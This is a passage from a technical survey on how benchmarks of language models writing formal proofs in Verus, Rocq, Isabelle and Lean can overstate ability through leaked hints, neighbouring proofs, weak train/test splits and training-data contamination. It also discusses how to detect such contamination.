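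Yang and colleagues note that the human proofs for Anvil's controller rely on long chains of lemmas, and that many of them depend on finding an inductive invariant. An invariant is a property that holds in every state a system can reach. To prove one, an engineer normally shows that it holds at the start and that no step can break it. This method can fail even when the property is true. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step never equals 5, but the method can't prove this directly, because the claim "the counter is not 5" allows a counter at 3, which would move to 5. The stronger claim "the counter is even" survives every step and implies the original claim. Finding the stronger claim is usually the hard part, so a helper lemma that states it gives away much of the answer.

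Working without the lemmas was also expensive. Opus 4.5 took an average of 31 minutes and cost $52 per task, rising to $96 per task for Anvil's controller. Yang and colleagues report that the cost rose about fourfold from the $13.65 average for normal tasks, but that average covers all 849 normal tasks, including 389 whose reference proofs needed no helper lemmas and which were probably easier. The increase is likely to be smaller on the 460 tasks whose reference proofs did need them.

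Part of an actual proof is an even stronger hint. When Yang and colleagues received Atmosphere, its developers had left 25 functions with complete specifications but unfinished proofs. Eight of the proofs were empty. The other 17 contained substantial work but used `assume` for one or two unproved facts. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of these 17 when given the developers' partial proofs, but only six when it started from scratch. On those six, the partial proofs cut the average time from 7.3 to 4.7 minutes.

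Seventeen functions from one project are a small sample, but a difference of ten is too large to dismiss. These seventeen also seem to have been hard. Sonnet 4.5 completed 23 of the 25 proofs overall, which implies that it proved seven of the eight functions for which the developers had left no partial proof. A test of finishing or repairing human proofs can therefore produce much higher scores than a test of writing them from scratch, for the same model on the same theorems.

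### How much neighbouring proofs help

Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, varied the context given to models for two projects in Rocq. The first was the theory of Haskell's base library from hs-to-coq, a tool that translates Haskell programs into Rocq. Many of the project's 187 theorems are about basic operations such as testing whether two values are equal. The second was Verdi, a framework for verifying distributed systems, with 579 theorems. Each of five models had one attempt at each theorem and received no error messages.

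The prompts drew on in-file context and dependencies. The in-file context was everything above the theorem in its source file, including the proofs of earlier theorems. The dependencies were the definitions and lemma statements the original proof used, so they contained the same kind of hint as VeriSoftBench's curated list. The table gives the results for two OpenAI models.

| Material in the prompt | hs-to-coq, GPT-4o | hs-to-coq, o4-mini | Verdi, GPT-4o | Verdi, o4-mini |
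|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-file context and dependencies | 49.2% | 51.9% | 30.6% | 29.7% |
| In-file context only | 44.4% | 43.3% | 29.4% | 30.6% |
| Dependencies only | 39.0% | 43.3% | 20.2% | 21.4% |
| Neither | 25.7% | 27.8% | 6.6% | 7.8% |

GPT-4o's success rate on Verdi was more than four times as high in the top row as in the bottom row, though the model and theorems were the same. Readers can learn little from a score on these projects without knowing what was in the prompt.

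The most useful comparison is between the top row and "dependencies only". For the latter, Bayazıt and colleagues removed the in-file context but kept the statements of any lemmas from that file that the original proof used. Both prompts therefore included those lemmas, and the top row added the rest of the file. This raised GPT-4o's score on Verdi from 117 theorems to 177, so neighbouring material can evidently help a lot even when a model already has the right lemmas.

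The experiment cannot separate the effect of neighbouring proofs from that of neighbouring statements, because the in-file context contains both. One Verdi theorem shows that a neighbouring statement alone can be enough for a model to find a proof. The theorem states that a node which has not joined the network cannot be in the list of failed nodes, and its original proof uses induction and takes 29 tactics. The theorem just above it states the contrapositive, that every failed node had joined. With the full prompt, o4-mini used that theorem to write a proof of four tactics.

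The reference proof never used that neighbouring theorem, so a list of the proof's dependencies would have omitted it. A curated prompt can therefore steer a model towards the authors' argument and away from a better one. The short proof is not a sign of leakage either, because any engineer reading the file could have found it, and CoqHammer, an older tool that searches for proofs without a language model, did find it.

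One test, based on the FSCQ file system, deliberately gives language models proofs as hints. FSCQ's developers proved that it meets its specification even if the computer crashes, including during recovery from an earlier crash. *Can Large Language Models Verify System Software?* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that models proved 38% of a sample of FSCQ's theorems. Other papers often quote this figure, usually without the test conditions.

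Qin and colleagues randomly chose half of FSCQ's theorems as a source of hints and tested the models only on the other half. They tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on all of that half, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a tenth of it, or about 5% of FSCQ's theorems. The prompt contained definitions and theorem statements from the current file and the files it imports, up to the point the proof had reached. If this was too long, they cut the earliest part. In the "vanilla" setting, the prompt contained no human proofs of other theorems. In the "hint" setting, it also included the human proofs from the hint half, because the team expected FSCQ's proofs to repeat the same patterns.

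The models built each proof one tactic at a time. At each query, the model generated up to eight next tactics, and the harness ran them in Rocq. The harness rejected any tactic that failed, took more than five seconds or led back to a goal it had already reached. It then continued from the open goal to whose preceding tactics the model had assigned the highest probability, for up to 128 queries per theorem.

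The 38% figure is GPT-4o's result in the hint setting. It measures how well the model could extend a project when it had access to many of that project's existing proofs. The hints greatly improved coverage. They also helped the models adapt to Crash Hoare Logic, the formal system that FSCQ's developers created for reasoning about crashes. With hints, the models proved more than half of the lemmas about it.

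The models succeeded mostly on theorems with short proofs. Coverage was 57% for theorems whose human proofs have fewer than 64 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Such theorems make up about 60% of FSCQ. If the sample had the same mix of lengths, coverage of theorems with longer proofs was about 10%. No model proved a theorem whose human proof exceeded 512 tokens.

More text did not always help. Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better with a window of a million tokens than with one of 128,000. The models failed to prove some very short theorems until Qin and colleagues handwrote prompts containing only the essential definitions. These prompts have the same problem as the curated list, because a person who selects the essential definitions has already worked out roughly how the proof should go.

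### When one test answer appears in another prompt

Including neighbouring proofs causes another problem if the theorems they prove are also test tasks. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (Ryan, Erfan and colleagues, 2026) calls this cross-theorem leakage. If a benchmark selects two theorems from one file and gives the model everything above each of them, the prompt for the later theorem will contain the reference proof of the earlier one.

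Their pilot study tested six models with downloadable weights on 100 theorems from CoqStoq, a collection of theorems from real Rocq projects. They put the candidates in a fixed order and accepted at most ten from any project. The model saw only the part of the file above its theorem, which excluded the theorem's reference proof. If a prompt contained the reference proof of another selected theorem, they dropped the affected theorem, took the next eligible one and checked again. Before any model attempted a theorem, they audited all the final prompts and fixed the protocol only once they found no exposed reference proofs. They also recorded each prompt's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the text is altered.

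The harm from cross-theorem leakage depends on the harness. If every task starts from a fresh prompt, a model that reads the proof of theorem A while working on theorem B cannot use it later on A. It has seen one more neighbouring proof, which matters only if A and B are similar. The risk is greater with an agent that keeps notes or files between tasks, because it could copy the proof into its answer for A.

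The audit covers only the proofs of selected theorems. A prompt can still contain the proofs of all the unselected theorems above the target, and one of these may be the closest match in the project. Ryan and colleagues have therefore shown that the model couldn't copy test answers from the prompt, but it could still have taken hints from neighbouring proofs. Such hints can't have inflated their results by much, because only 21 of the 600 attempts succeeded.

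The earlier studies differ sharply by this standard. Bayazıt and colleagues tested all the theorems in their two collections, so a prompt with in-file context normally contained the answers to other tasks. Each model had one attempt per theorem and no memory of its other attempts, which limits how much this leakage could distort the results. Qin and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the theorems they used as hints out of the test.

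### What an agent can find for itself

When a model receives only a prompt, an auditor can read everything the model saw. A coding agent can also open files and run commands, so the benchmark's builder has to control its whole environment. Yang and colleagues ran every agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. For each task, they made sure the container held no proofs from the project the task came from. The agent had the task file, a program that detects forbidden changes, and Verus with a copy of its standard library. This isolation was essential because the agents could run any command without asking for permission.

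A benchmark builder who gives an agent the whole repository has to remove more than the proofs in the current source files. Git keeps earlier versions of each file, so the agent may be able to recover a deleted proof with one command. Lean and Rocq also store proofs in compiled libraries and have commands that print them. The builder should therefore remove the project's Git history and recompile its libraries after replacing the proofs with holes. VeruSAGE-Bench avoids most of these problems by using standalone files.

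Deleting local copies does not remove copies on the internet. Seven of the eight projects in VeruSAGE-Bench were already public when Yang and colleagues ran their tests, and an agent with an unrestricted connection could have downloaded their proofs. The paper does not mention whether the team blocked web access. Cutting the connection completely is often impossible, because the agent has to communicate with a model running on a company's servers. The builder can instead allow connections to those servers and block all others. The builder must also turn off any web search tool the company provides, because it runs outside the container and would not be affected by a block on the container's connections.

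Logs provide a second check. Yang and colleagues have released the logs of every run, so anyone can search them for commands that download files or open web pages. Readers can't do this when builders publish only a success rate.

### Whether to hide neighbouring proofs

Hiding all the proofs in a project makes leakage less likely but makes the test less like real work. An engineer who adds a function to a verified system reads the proofs of similar functions and copies what is useful. Zhong and Si designed RagVerus to give a model similar help. This harness searches the repository for functions similar to the target and shows the model each one with and without its proof. The search excludes the target's own proof to prevent leakage. RagVerus also retrieves code that the target may depend on. Together, the two kinds of retrieval raised the success rate on RVBench by a relative 27%, but this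 figure does not show how much of the gain came from the example proofs.

The argument from realism is good for proofs that existed when the engineer started work, but a finished repository also contains the helper lemmas the engineer invented for the theorem and any later proofs adapted from it. For example, a model might be asked to prove `soundness_to_u32` when it can read the proof of `soundness_to_u64`. If the engineer wrote the 64-bit proof first, the model is in the same position as the engineer was. If the engineer adapted the 64-bit proof from the 32-bit one, it is close to a copy of the answer.

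The fairest context would therefore be the repository as it stood just before the authors proved the theorem. Git history can sometimes provide this, although authors often add many proofs in a single commit. Showing only the text above the theorem, as Ryan and colleagues do, is an easier approximation, but that text can still include helper lemmas that the authors went back and inserted.

By this standard, VeruSAGE-Bench's normal tasks give the model too much help by including the statements of helper lemmas, some of which the engineer had to invent. They also give it too little, because they hide neighbouring proofs that an engineer could have read. A model's score could therefore be higher or lower than it would be in the original project. For a new project with no proofs to imitate, the version without helper lemmas is a better guide.

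Yang and colleagues have since added a version that returns each task to its original repository, where an agent has to find the relevant code and may be able to imitate other proofs. Their early trials suggest this will take more time and money. With the project's own proofs removed, Sonnet 4.5 proved all three IronKV tasks they tried in the full project, but it took 1.6 times as long and cost 2.2 times as much as with standalone files. In Atmosphere, which has more than 150 files, it proved one of two tasks. On the other, which it had solved as a standalone file, it exceeded its usage limit after an hour and 13.8 million tokens. Running the same tasks in the repository with and without the neighbouring proofs would show how much of a score depends on imitation.

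## How theorems are divided between training and test

Reference proofs can leak through training even when they are kept out of the prompt. Many proof-writing systems are built by fine-tuning a general language model, which means training it further, on proofs from verified projects. The training proofs and test theorems usually come from the same collection. The rule that divides them, called the split, determines how closely a test theorem resembles those the model was trained on. Most collections also have a validation part, which researchers use to choose settings.

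The table lists the main kinds of split. A premise is any lemma or definition that a proof uses.

| Split | What the test part contains | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by theorem | Single theorems whose neighbours are mostly in training | The model can fill gaps in a project it has studied |
| By file | Whole source files | It can prove the theorems in a new file of a familiar project |
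| By session or module | A whole component | It can work on a new component of a familiar project |
| By project | Every theorem of certain projects | It can work on a project it was not trained on |
| By date | Theorems written after a certain day | It can prove theorems that did not exist when its training ended |
| By premise | Theorems whose proofs use a premise that no training proof uses | It can use lemmas it has never seen in use |

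None of these splits is wrong in itself. A team that maintains a verified kernel and trains a model on its own proofs mostly wants to know how the model does on the next lemma or file, and a split by theorem or file comes close to measuring that. *QEDCartographer* (2024), which describes a proof-search system based on reinforcement learning, splits by file, with 162 proof files for training and 13 files containing 507 theorems for testing. The split comes from Proverbot9001, an older system tested mainly on the CompCert compiler. The problem is using a score from a random split as evidence about new projects.

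A split also controls only the fine-tuning data, not the public proofs that the general model may have met in its original training.

### Near-duplicates and lemma families

Splitting theorems at random leaks test material into the training set because large proof developments contain many near-duplicates, which are theorems whose statements and proofs closely match those of other theorems. Engineers write them because they often need to prove the same property for every operation, data type or register.

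*LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example from mathematics with two neighbouring Mathlib lemmas about quaternions, a number system with an operation called conjugation. One lemma simplifies the conjugate of "conj(*a*) times *b*", and the other simplifies the conjugate of "*a* times conj(*b*)". Both have the same one-line proof, which rewrites the goal with two earlier lemmas. A model that has seen the proof of one lemma can prove the other by repeating it.

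Verified software has similar families, though the proofs do not always match so exactly. *Rango* (Thompson, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair of theorems from CompCert, `val_inject_compose` and `memval_inject_compose`. Both state that if one memory mapping relates item A to item B, and another relates B to C, then the combined mapping relates A to C. The first theorem is about values, and the second is about values as stored in memory. The opening of the first proof also works for the second, but the whole proof does not. The prover Rango, which works in Rocq and looks up similar proofs as it goes, started the second proof in the same way and later cited the first theorem as a lemma. The two theorems are in different files, so even a split by file could put one in training and the other in the test.

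In seL4, the reference proof of one lemma about memory faults cites `getDFSR_inv`, `getFAR_inv` and `getIFSR_inv`. Judging by their names and how the proof uses them, each states that reading a particular fault register leaves a given condition true. Their own proofs probably differ in little more than the register's name.

Proofs for several processors seem to be an even richer source of near-duplicates, though the documented cases are less clear-cut. seL4 has proofs for more than one processor, but *FVEL* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extracted only the ARM version for FVELER, its dataset of seL4 theorems. FVELER therefore has no pairs that differ only in the processor, although according to its documentation some of the remaining proofs may be very similar to others.

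The s2n-bignum library has hand-tuned routines for both ARM and x86. Of the 859 theorems in its benchmark that state a whole routine is correct, 437 are for ARM and 422 for x86, according to Rao and colleagues. Many presumably come in pairs, one for each processor, although the paper does not measure how similar they are. The two theorems in a pair would describe the same arithmetic result, but their proofs would trace different instructions, so a model trained on one would learn the outline of the other proof but not its full script. Small lemmas about machine words are a bigger leakage risk, because some do not mention a processor and could have the same proof in both halves of the library. Rao and colleagues provide no training set, so anyone who makes one from this library should keep all versions of a routine on the same side of the split.

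### An illustrative calculation

FVELER shows how rarely a random split separates a test theorem from its relatives. Lin and colleagues divided 28,273 of its theorems at random and put 26,081 of them, or 92%, in the training set. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a test theorem has *k* near-duplicates among the other theorems. Each has a probability of about 0.92 of being in training, so

P(at least one in training) ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.92)^*k*.

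A test theorem with one near-duplicate has a 92% chance of having it in the training set, and a test theorem with two has a 99.4% chance of having at least one there. Even if only half of the theorems were in training, the chance for a theorem with two near-duplicates would still be 75%.

The effect on a score depends on how common such families are and how much they help. If 40% of the test theorems had two near-duplicates each, and a model proved 90% of theorems with a near-duplicate in training but only 50% of the others, it would score about 66% on the random split. If the builder kept each family on one side of the split, and the theorems in families were no easier than the rest, the same method would score 50%. These rates are invented because nobody has published a count of near-duplicates in FVELER, so readers cannot correct a score for them.

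### The seL4 results by split

FVELER has 29,125 theorems. Besides randomly split training, validation (1,115) and test (1,077) sets, it has a "test-hard" set of 852 theorems from three Isabelle sessions, SysInit, SysInitExamples and LibTest. No theorem from these sessions appears in the other sets, so reporting both test scores gives results for a random split and a split by session of the same project.

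He and colleagues did this with the step-by-step prover described earlier. They replayed the training proofs in Isabelle and recorded the goal before each command, which gave them 181,887 pairs of a goal and the human's next step. They fine-tuned two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, on these pairs. To prove a theorem, the system repeatedly selects up to five promising goals and uses the model to generate 128 possible next steps for each. When Isabelle rejects a step, the system tries to repair it by changing the tactic or substituting a lemma with a similar name. It drops goals that duplicate others or have counterexamples, and ranks the rest by the probabilities the model gave to the steps leading to them. If the search fails, it passes the 16 best goals to Sledgehammer.

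The models gained nearly all of their skill with seL4 from the training set. Without fine-tuning, and with Sledgehammer switched off, Mistral-7B proved 0.0% of the theorems and Qwen3-1.7B proved 0.1%. After fine-tuning, they proved 59.8% and 57.1%. The relation between the training and test theorems therefore matters a great deal for this system.

The table gives success rates for the full system and for three of the methods He and colleagues compared it with.

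| Method | Validation (random) | Test (random) | Test-hard (separate sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, Mistral-7B | 79.8% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| Full system, Qwen3-1.7B | 73.6% | 74.9% | 61.1% |
| FVEL, fine-tuned to write whole proofs | 8.9% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted with examples | 6.1% | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| Sledgehammer alone | 40.5% | 39.5% | 40.9% |

On unfamiliar sessions, the success rate fell by 14 percentage points for the Qwen3-1.7B system and probably by about 11 for the Mistral-7B system. The reported figures imply a 19-point drop for Mistral-7B, but the 89.0% given for the test set is probably a mistake. The same paper reports 811 proved theorems and 199 unsolved ones in that set, which gives a success rate of 80% and agrees with the validation result. The validation and test sets are both random samples of about a thousand theorems from the same pool, so a nine-point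 gap between them would be very unlikely by chance, and the Qwen3-1.7B system shows no such gap. For test-hard, the counts of 568 proved and 252 unsolved give 69%, close to the table's figure.

Lin and colleagues' statistics suggest that the test-hard theorems are easier than those in the random test set, although greater difficulty could still explain part of the drop. Test-hard proofs average 5.5 steps, against 8.1 in the random test set, and their files have an average import depth of 31, against 74. Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe the test-hard theorems as more challenging and deeper in seL4's network of imports. Sledgehammer, which did not learn from the training set in this comparison, did equally well on both sets. Mistral and Llama also did about equally well on both before fine-tuning, at 2.4% and 2.2% for Mistral and 3.6% and 3.2% for Llama.

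This suggests that unfamiliarity explains much of the drop, but it is not conclusive. Sledgehammer fails on about 60% of the theorems in each set, and we can't tell from its score whether those are harder in one set than the other. Many seL4 theorems also need special-purpose tactics that it does not use. GPT-4o's success rate halved on test-hard even though nobody had fine-tuned it on seL4, which suggests that the theorems there are harder. But its prompts included worked examples, which may have suited the main sessions better, and it proved too few theorems to be strong evidence either way.

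A better control would keep the test theorems the same and change the training data. For example, researchers could set aside some SysInit theorems as a test and train two models on sets of equal size, one without SysInit and one with the rest of it. Theorem difficulty could not then explain a difference between the two scores. The difference would still reflect both copying from near-duplicates and useful general knowledge of SysInit, such as its definitions and which tactics work on them. A third model, trained on SysInit without the near-duplicates of the test theorems, would separate these two effects.

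He and colleagues also applied their seL4-trained system to other Isabelle projects. Because the system falls back on Sledgehammer, its lead over Sledgehammer is more informative than its raw score. With Mistral-7B, that lead was 39 points on seL4's validation set and 29 on test-hard. It was 33 points on a model of x86 instructions, which He and colleagues consider close to seL4 in subject, but only 10 on a floating-point library and 7 on a verified solver for Boolean formulas. Training on seL4 evidently helps with other projects, but much less when their subjects are distant from seL4's. The x86 project has only 86 theorems, so its exact rank among these results is uncertain.

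### Holding out whole projects

CoqGym has the best-known project split. Yang and Deng built it from 123 Rocq projects in mathematics, hardware, programming languages and other fields (*Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants*, 2019). They assigned each whole project to training (43,844 proofs), validation (13,875) or test (13,137). Their model proved 12.2% of the test theorems, while the best of Rocq's simple built-in tactics proved 4.9%. Researchers still use this test set. *Understanding and Improving Automated Proof Synthesis for Interactive Theorem Provers* (2026) ran several tools on its 27 projects, but could compare all six tools in the study only on the 8,879 theorems that the tools had in common.

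CoqStoq, which Thompson and colleagues collected from GitHub to train and test Rango, is larger, with 196,929 theorems from 2,226 repositories. Twelve projects with 10,396 theorems form the test set, six form the validation set, and the rest are for training. Holding out a repository does not prevent leakage if a training repository contains a copy of its files, so they dropped any training file in which a theorem's statement exactly matched one in the validation or test set. This removes straightforward copies, but a theorem with a renamed variable can remain in the training set if no other theorem in its file matches.

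Thompson and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the control described above. They trained Rango twice, once on CoqStoq's project split and once on a random split by file, which let the model train on other files from the test projects. They compared the two versions on 500 theorems that were in both test sets, and repeated the experiment with parts of Rango's retrieval switched off.

| Version of Rango | Trained on other projects | Trained on other files too |
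|---|---|---|
| Full version | 32.0% | 36.8% |
| Without retrieved lemmas | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Without retrieved proofs | 22.2% | 28.0% |
| Without either | 17.8% | 25.4% |

Training on other files from the same project raised the score in all four versions, by about 4 to 8 points. The theorems were the same in both columns, so their difficulty cannot explain the increase. The full version gained 24 theorems out of 500, though the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Because the split was by file, most lemmas next to a test theorem were absent from training. A random split by theorem would have included most of them, which might have made the increase larger.

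The rows also show a limit of project splits, which can keep a project's proofs out of the training data while the harness still puts them in the prompt. Rango proved 17.8% of the theorems in unfamiliar projects without retrieval, and 32.0% when it could look up lemmas and finished proofs from earlier in the same file or from files it imports. Those proofs came from the test project itself, which Thompson and colleagues disclose and treat as the purpose of the tool. Rango gained more from reading the project's proofs during the test than from training on other files in the project.

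Splitting by project also leaves fewer independent observations than there are theorems. CompCert supplies 6,091 of CoqStoq's 10,396 test theorems, or 59%, so Rango's overall score of 32.0% is largely its score on CompCert (32.5%). Its scores on the other projects ranged from 13% to 83%, so a different dozen projects could easily have given a noticeably different total. FVELER's test-hard set has the same weakness because its 852 theorems come from only three sessions.

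Taking development and test theorems from separate projects is useful even when nobody trains a model, because researchers who adjust a prompt until it works on certain theorems have fitted it to them. Ryan and colleagues tried out their procedure on 20 development theorems from projects not represented in their main test. They also rejected any test theorem whose statement repeated that of one they had already selected.

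### Shared libraries and unfamiliar premises

Projects overlap because they import the same libraries. Rocq's standard library is itself one of the projects in CoqGym, and Yang and Deng note that many of the others need a mathematics library called math-comp. At an average proof step, more than 10,000 premises are available from the surrounding files and imported libraries. A library lemma can therefore appear many times in the training data, and the model can use it again in a test project that was not in that data.

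For most purposes this is fair, because an engineer who starts a new Rocq project will import those libraries too. A good score on CoqGym shows that a model can work in a new project that uses familiar libraries, but it is weaker evidence that the model can work on a system like seL4, whose developers wrote much of their own library and special tactics.

Yang, Swope and colleagues tried to close this gap by splitting theorems according to the premises their proofs use. Their benchmark has 98,734 theorems from Mathlib, and in one version every test proof must use at least one premise that no training proof uses. Under this rule, if the first quaternion lemma is in the training set, the second cannot be in the test set, because both rely on the same two lemmas.

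ReProver, which was trained on the training set, proved 51.2% of the test theorems under a random split and 26.3% under the premise split. Memorisation does not seem to explain the whole 25-point drop, because methods that learned nothing from the training set also fell sharply. `tidy`, a Lean tactic that follows fixed heuristics, went from 23.8% to 5.3%, and GPT-4 without fine-tuning went from 29.0% to 7.4%. The theorems in the premise split are evidently much harder, partly because each test proof must use a new premise, which excludes theorems that need only a basic tactic and no premises.

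Comparing these drops does not give a reliable estimate of leakage. ReProver lost about six points more than `tidy`, which could be the effect of memorisation. In relative terms, however, `tidy` dropped more, losing over three quarters of its successes while ReProver lost about half. Training ReProver twice and testing both versions on the same theorems, as Thompson and colleagues did with Rango, would have given a clearer answer.

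The rule also misses some near-duplicates. Suppose two proofs use the same tactics in the same order, but one cites a lemma about writing to a slot and the other a lemma about clearing it. If no training proof uses the lemma about clearing, the second theorem qualifies for the test, although a model can prove it by changing one name. The same would be true of proofs for two processors if each processor's lemmas have their own names. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) objects more generally that premise splits and date cutoffs limit contamination within a fixed set of tasks but do not supply new ones.

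### When statements cross the split

A split by theorem keeps test proofs out of training, but not test statements, because theorems cite one another. For example, the proof of the seL4 theorem about swapping two capabilities cites `set_cap_valid_objs`, an earlier lemma about a single write. If a random split puts the swap theorem in training and the lemma in the test set, the training data pair a goal about swapping with a command that names the lemma. The leak is mild because the model can learn that the lemma exists and what it is good for, but not how to prove it.

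The opposite split helps the model more. If the lemma is in training and the swap theorem is in the test, the model has already studied the name, statement and proof of the main result it needs.

Knowing a lemma's name helps a lot in the system built by He and colleagues, because the model's prompt contains only the current goal and no list of available lemmas. The model has to recall the name from training, or produce one close enough for the repair step to find the right lemma. He and colleagues found that about 61% of the errors in failed searches on the validation set came from steps that cited a lemma, method or constant that did not exist in that context. With a random split, the model sees many of the names it will need during training. In a new session, the names of the session's own lemmas are unfamiliar, which could account for part of the drop on test-hard even if seL4 had no near-duplicates.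 Giving the model a list of available lemmas would test this explanation.

Whether such knowledge is unfair depends on the order in which the proofs were written, as it does for material in the prompt. A random split ignores this order, so the model can train on theorems that build on the ones it is tested on. A stricter split would train the model only on files that the test file could import. FVELER's test-hard set comes closer to this than a random set does, because Lin and colleagues chose sessions that few other parts of seL4 import. Few training proofs are therefore likely to cite theorems from those sessions.

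Training and test sets can share specifications even when no theorem cites another. If a researcher trained a model on the ARM half of s2n-bignum and tested it on the x86 half, the training data would include the arithmetic that many of the x86 routines must perform and show how human experts broke down the proofs for ARM. This split would be a good test of whether a model can port a verified library to new hardware. To test whether it can verify an unfamiliar routine, the researcher would have to hold out both the ARM and x86 versions.

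## What a model may have memorised, and what its proofs reveal

A general model's original training data may already include the proofs, however carefully researchers split their theorems into training and test sets. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually have to judge contamination indirectly, often by comparing a model's proofs with the human ones.

### Degrees of contamination

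In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) distinguish exact leakage, where a test item appears word for word in the training data, from semantic leakage, where the training data contain an equivalent item in different words. Proof tasks need finer categories, because a theorem's statement, its proof and the idea behind the proof can each leak separately.

| In the training data | What the model can bring to the test | Effect on the test |
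|---|---|---|
| The reference proof | A script that passes the checker as it stands | Spoils it |
| A port or near-duplicate | A script that needs small changes | Usually spoils it |
| A paper describing the argument | The plan, perhaps including the key lemma | Depends on the claim |
| The statement alone | Familiarity with the goal | Little |
| The library in general | Definitions, lemma names and tactics | None |

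The last column is based on the assumption that readers want to know how the model would do on a theorem nobody has proved yet. Knowledge therefore counts as contamination only if it exists because somebody has already finished the proof, and the rest is ordinary competence. Familiarity with seL4's definitions and tactics gives a model no unfair advantage, since any engineer on the project knows them too. Having seen the theorem's statement is harmless by itself because the prompt contains it, but in a public repository the proof nearly always comes right after the statement, so the model may have seen both.

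Research papers are harder to classify as fair or unfair knowledge. Yang and colleagues report that all eight systems in VeruSAGE-Bench feature in research papers, and a paper that states an inductive invariant supplies what is often the hardest step of the proof. An engineer who verifies a well-known protocol can read such papers, so a model's knowledge of them is fair if the claim is about well-known protocols. It is not fair if the claim is about new protocols, because their designers have no such papers to read.

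*Large Lemma Miners* (2025), which tests language models on induction proofs for hardware, has examples of two of these degrees. Some of its problems had been public long enough to be in the models' training data, but the researchers knew of no published copies of the helper lemmas the model has to find. They were more concerned about problems they had adapted from a Microsoft collection in another language, because loop invariants for the originals might be online.

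A model may also remember the names of lemmas without remembering any proofs. He and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 the statement of the seL4 theorem about swapping two capabilities, with web search switched off. One answer cited `set_cap_valid_objs`, the lemma that the human proof relies on, although the statement does not mention the `set_cap` operation. It also cited `hoare_seq_ext`, which does not exist, so Isabelle rejected the answer. Neither model found a proof, even after several rounds of error messages.

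The model had almost certainly learned something about seL4, but we can't tell from the answer where it learned it. It could have seen the name in the lemma's own statement, in other proofs that cite it, or in the proof of the swap theorem itself, or it could have built the name from seL4's usual pattern of an operation followed by a property. In any case, the name helps the model in the same way as the lists of relevant lemmas that some benchmarks put in the prompt. Knowledge of seL4 counts as competence if the claim is that the model can extend seL4, but if the claim is about new projects, it is an advantage the model would not have there.

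A model can also score lower because it remembers names from an older version of a library than the one the benchmark uses. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) examines failed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover, a model specialised in Lean. Of the model's single-step failures, 19% contained names that Lean did not recognise, and 93% of those names were Mathlib names that have since changed, such as `add_right_neg`, now `add_neg_cancel`.

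For some related tasks, grading can help separate recitation from understanding. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) mentions SysMoBench, in which models write specifications of real systems, and the specifications are checked partly against traces of what the systems did. A model that recites a textbook protocol can fail this check where the real system departs from the textbook. A proof task has no such check, because the statement to be proved is fixed.

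### Searching the training data

The most direct way to detect contamination is to look for the test items in the training data. A common method compares n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. A small *n* flags many harmless phrases, while a large *n* can miss a copy in which a single name was changed.

*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), which describes a model for proving mathematical theorems in Lean, checks for shared runs of five tokens in Lean code and ten in English. The team also strips the variable names and constants from each proof and compares the tactic structure that remains, which catches copies that differ only in their names. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting only identical statements of at least 20 tokens after removing the proofs and replacing each theorem's name with a neutral one. That team found 29 of their 2,137 evaluation problems (1.4%) in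 the training data. This is a minimum, because they did not count approximate matches.

Teams can run these checks because they have their own training data, but a team that starts from another company's base model can usually check only the data it adds. To study a general model, Zhou and colleagues chose StarCoder, whose makers published both the model and its training data. They compared the Python, Java and C/C++ parts of that data with 83 software engineering benchmarks. These benchmarks include tasks such as writing functions and repairing bugs, but no formal proofs.

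The search required 1.7 trillion comparisons. MinHash made this feasible by reducing each text to a short list of numbers that similar texts tend to share. For pairs that looked alike, the program computed the Jaccard similarity of their two-token runs, which is the number of runs in both texts divided by the number in at least one. It flagged about 6,700 pairs with a similarity above 0.7. Annotators read these pairs and confirmed 1,950 as duplicates.

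Zhou and colleagues found average leakage rates of 4.8% for the Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C/C++. These averages give every benchmark equal weight, so a few badly affected ones raise them considerably. QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs, had leaked completely because the training data contained a copy of its repository. Across all the Python benchmarks, 606 of about 46,000 items had leaked, or 1.3%.

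Most proof benchmarks resemble BugsInPy and SWE-Bench more closely than they do the average benchmark, because their tasks also come from public repositories. The leakage rate was 11.0% for BugsInPy and 8.7% for SWE-Bench. Neither figure is an estimate for proofs, and other models may have trained on much more public data than StarCoder did.

Leaked items may also be easier for a model. On the programming benchmark APPS, the largest StarCoder model tested solved 4.4% of the leaked problems at its first attempt and 0.9% of the others, a ratio of 4.9. The evidence is weaker than this ratio suggests, because only 108 APPS problems had leaked, so the 4.4% corresponds to fewer than five successes. Many of the leaked problems also came from repositories of solutions to popular coding exercises, which may be easier than the rest even without leakage. The model failed on more than 95% of the leaked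 problems, so having an answer in the training data does not mean that a model can reproduce it.

When the training data are secret, researchers can try a membership test, which infers from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the words of the text. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 1,300 items, half of which had leaked. Among the items with the lowest perplexity, typically only 40% to 50% had leaked, so the test did no better than guessing. One likely reason is that some texts are easy to predict even if the model has never seen them. Many short proofs consist of one or two common tactics, so the problem should be at least as serious for proofs.

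The likelihood a model assigns to a text is much more informative when compared with the likelihood from a copy that did not train on that text. Bisharat and colleagues split a set of formal specifications in half and fine-tuned two copies of the same Qwen model, one on each half. For 108 of 110 specifications, the copy that had trained on the specification gave it a higher likelihood than the other copy did. Comparing the copies cancels out how predictable the text is and leaves the effect of training on it. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model, because they have no copy that trained on everything except the benchmark.

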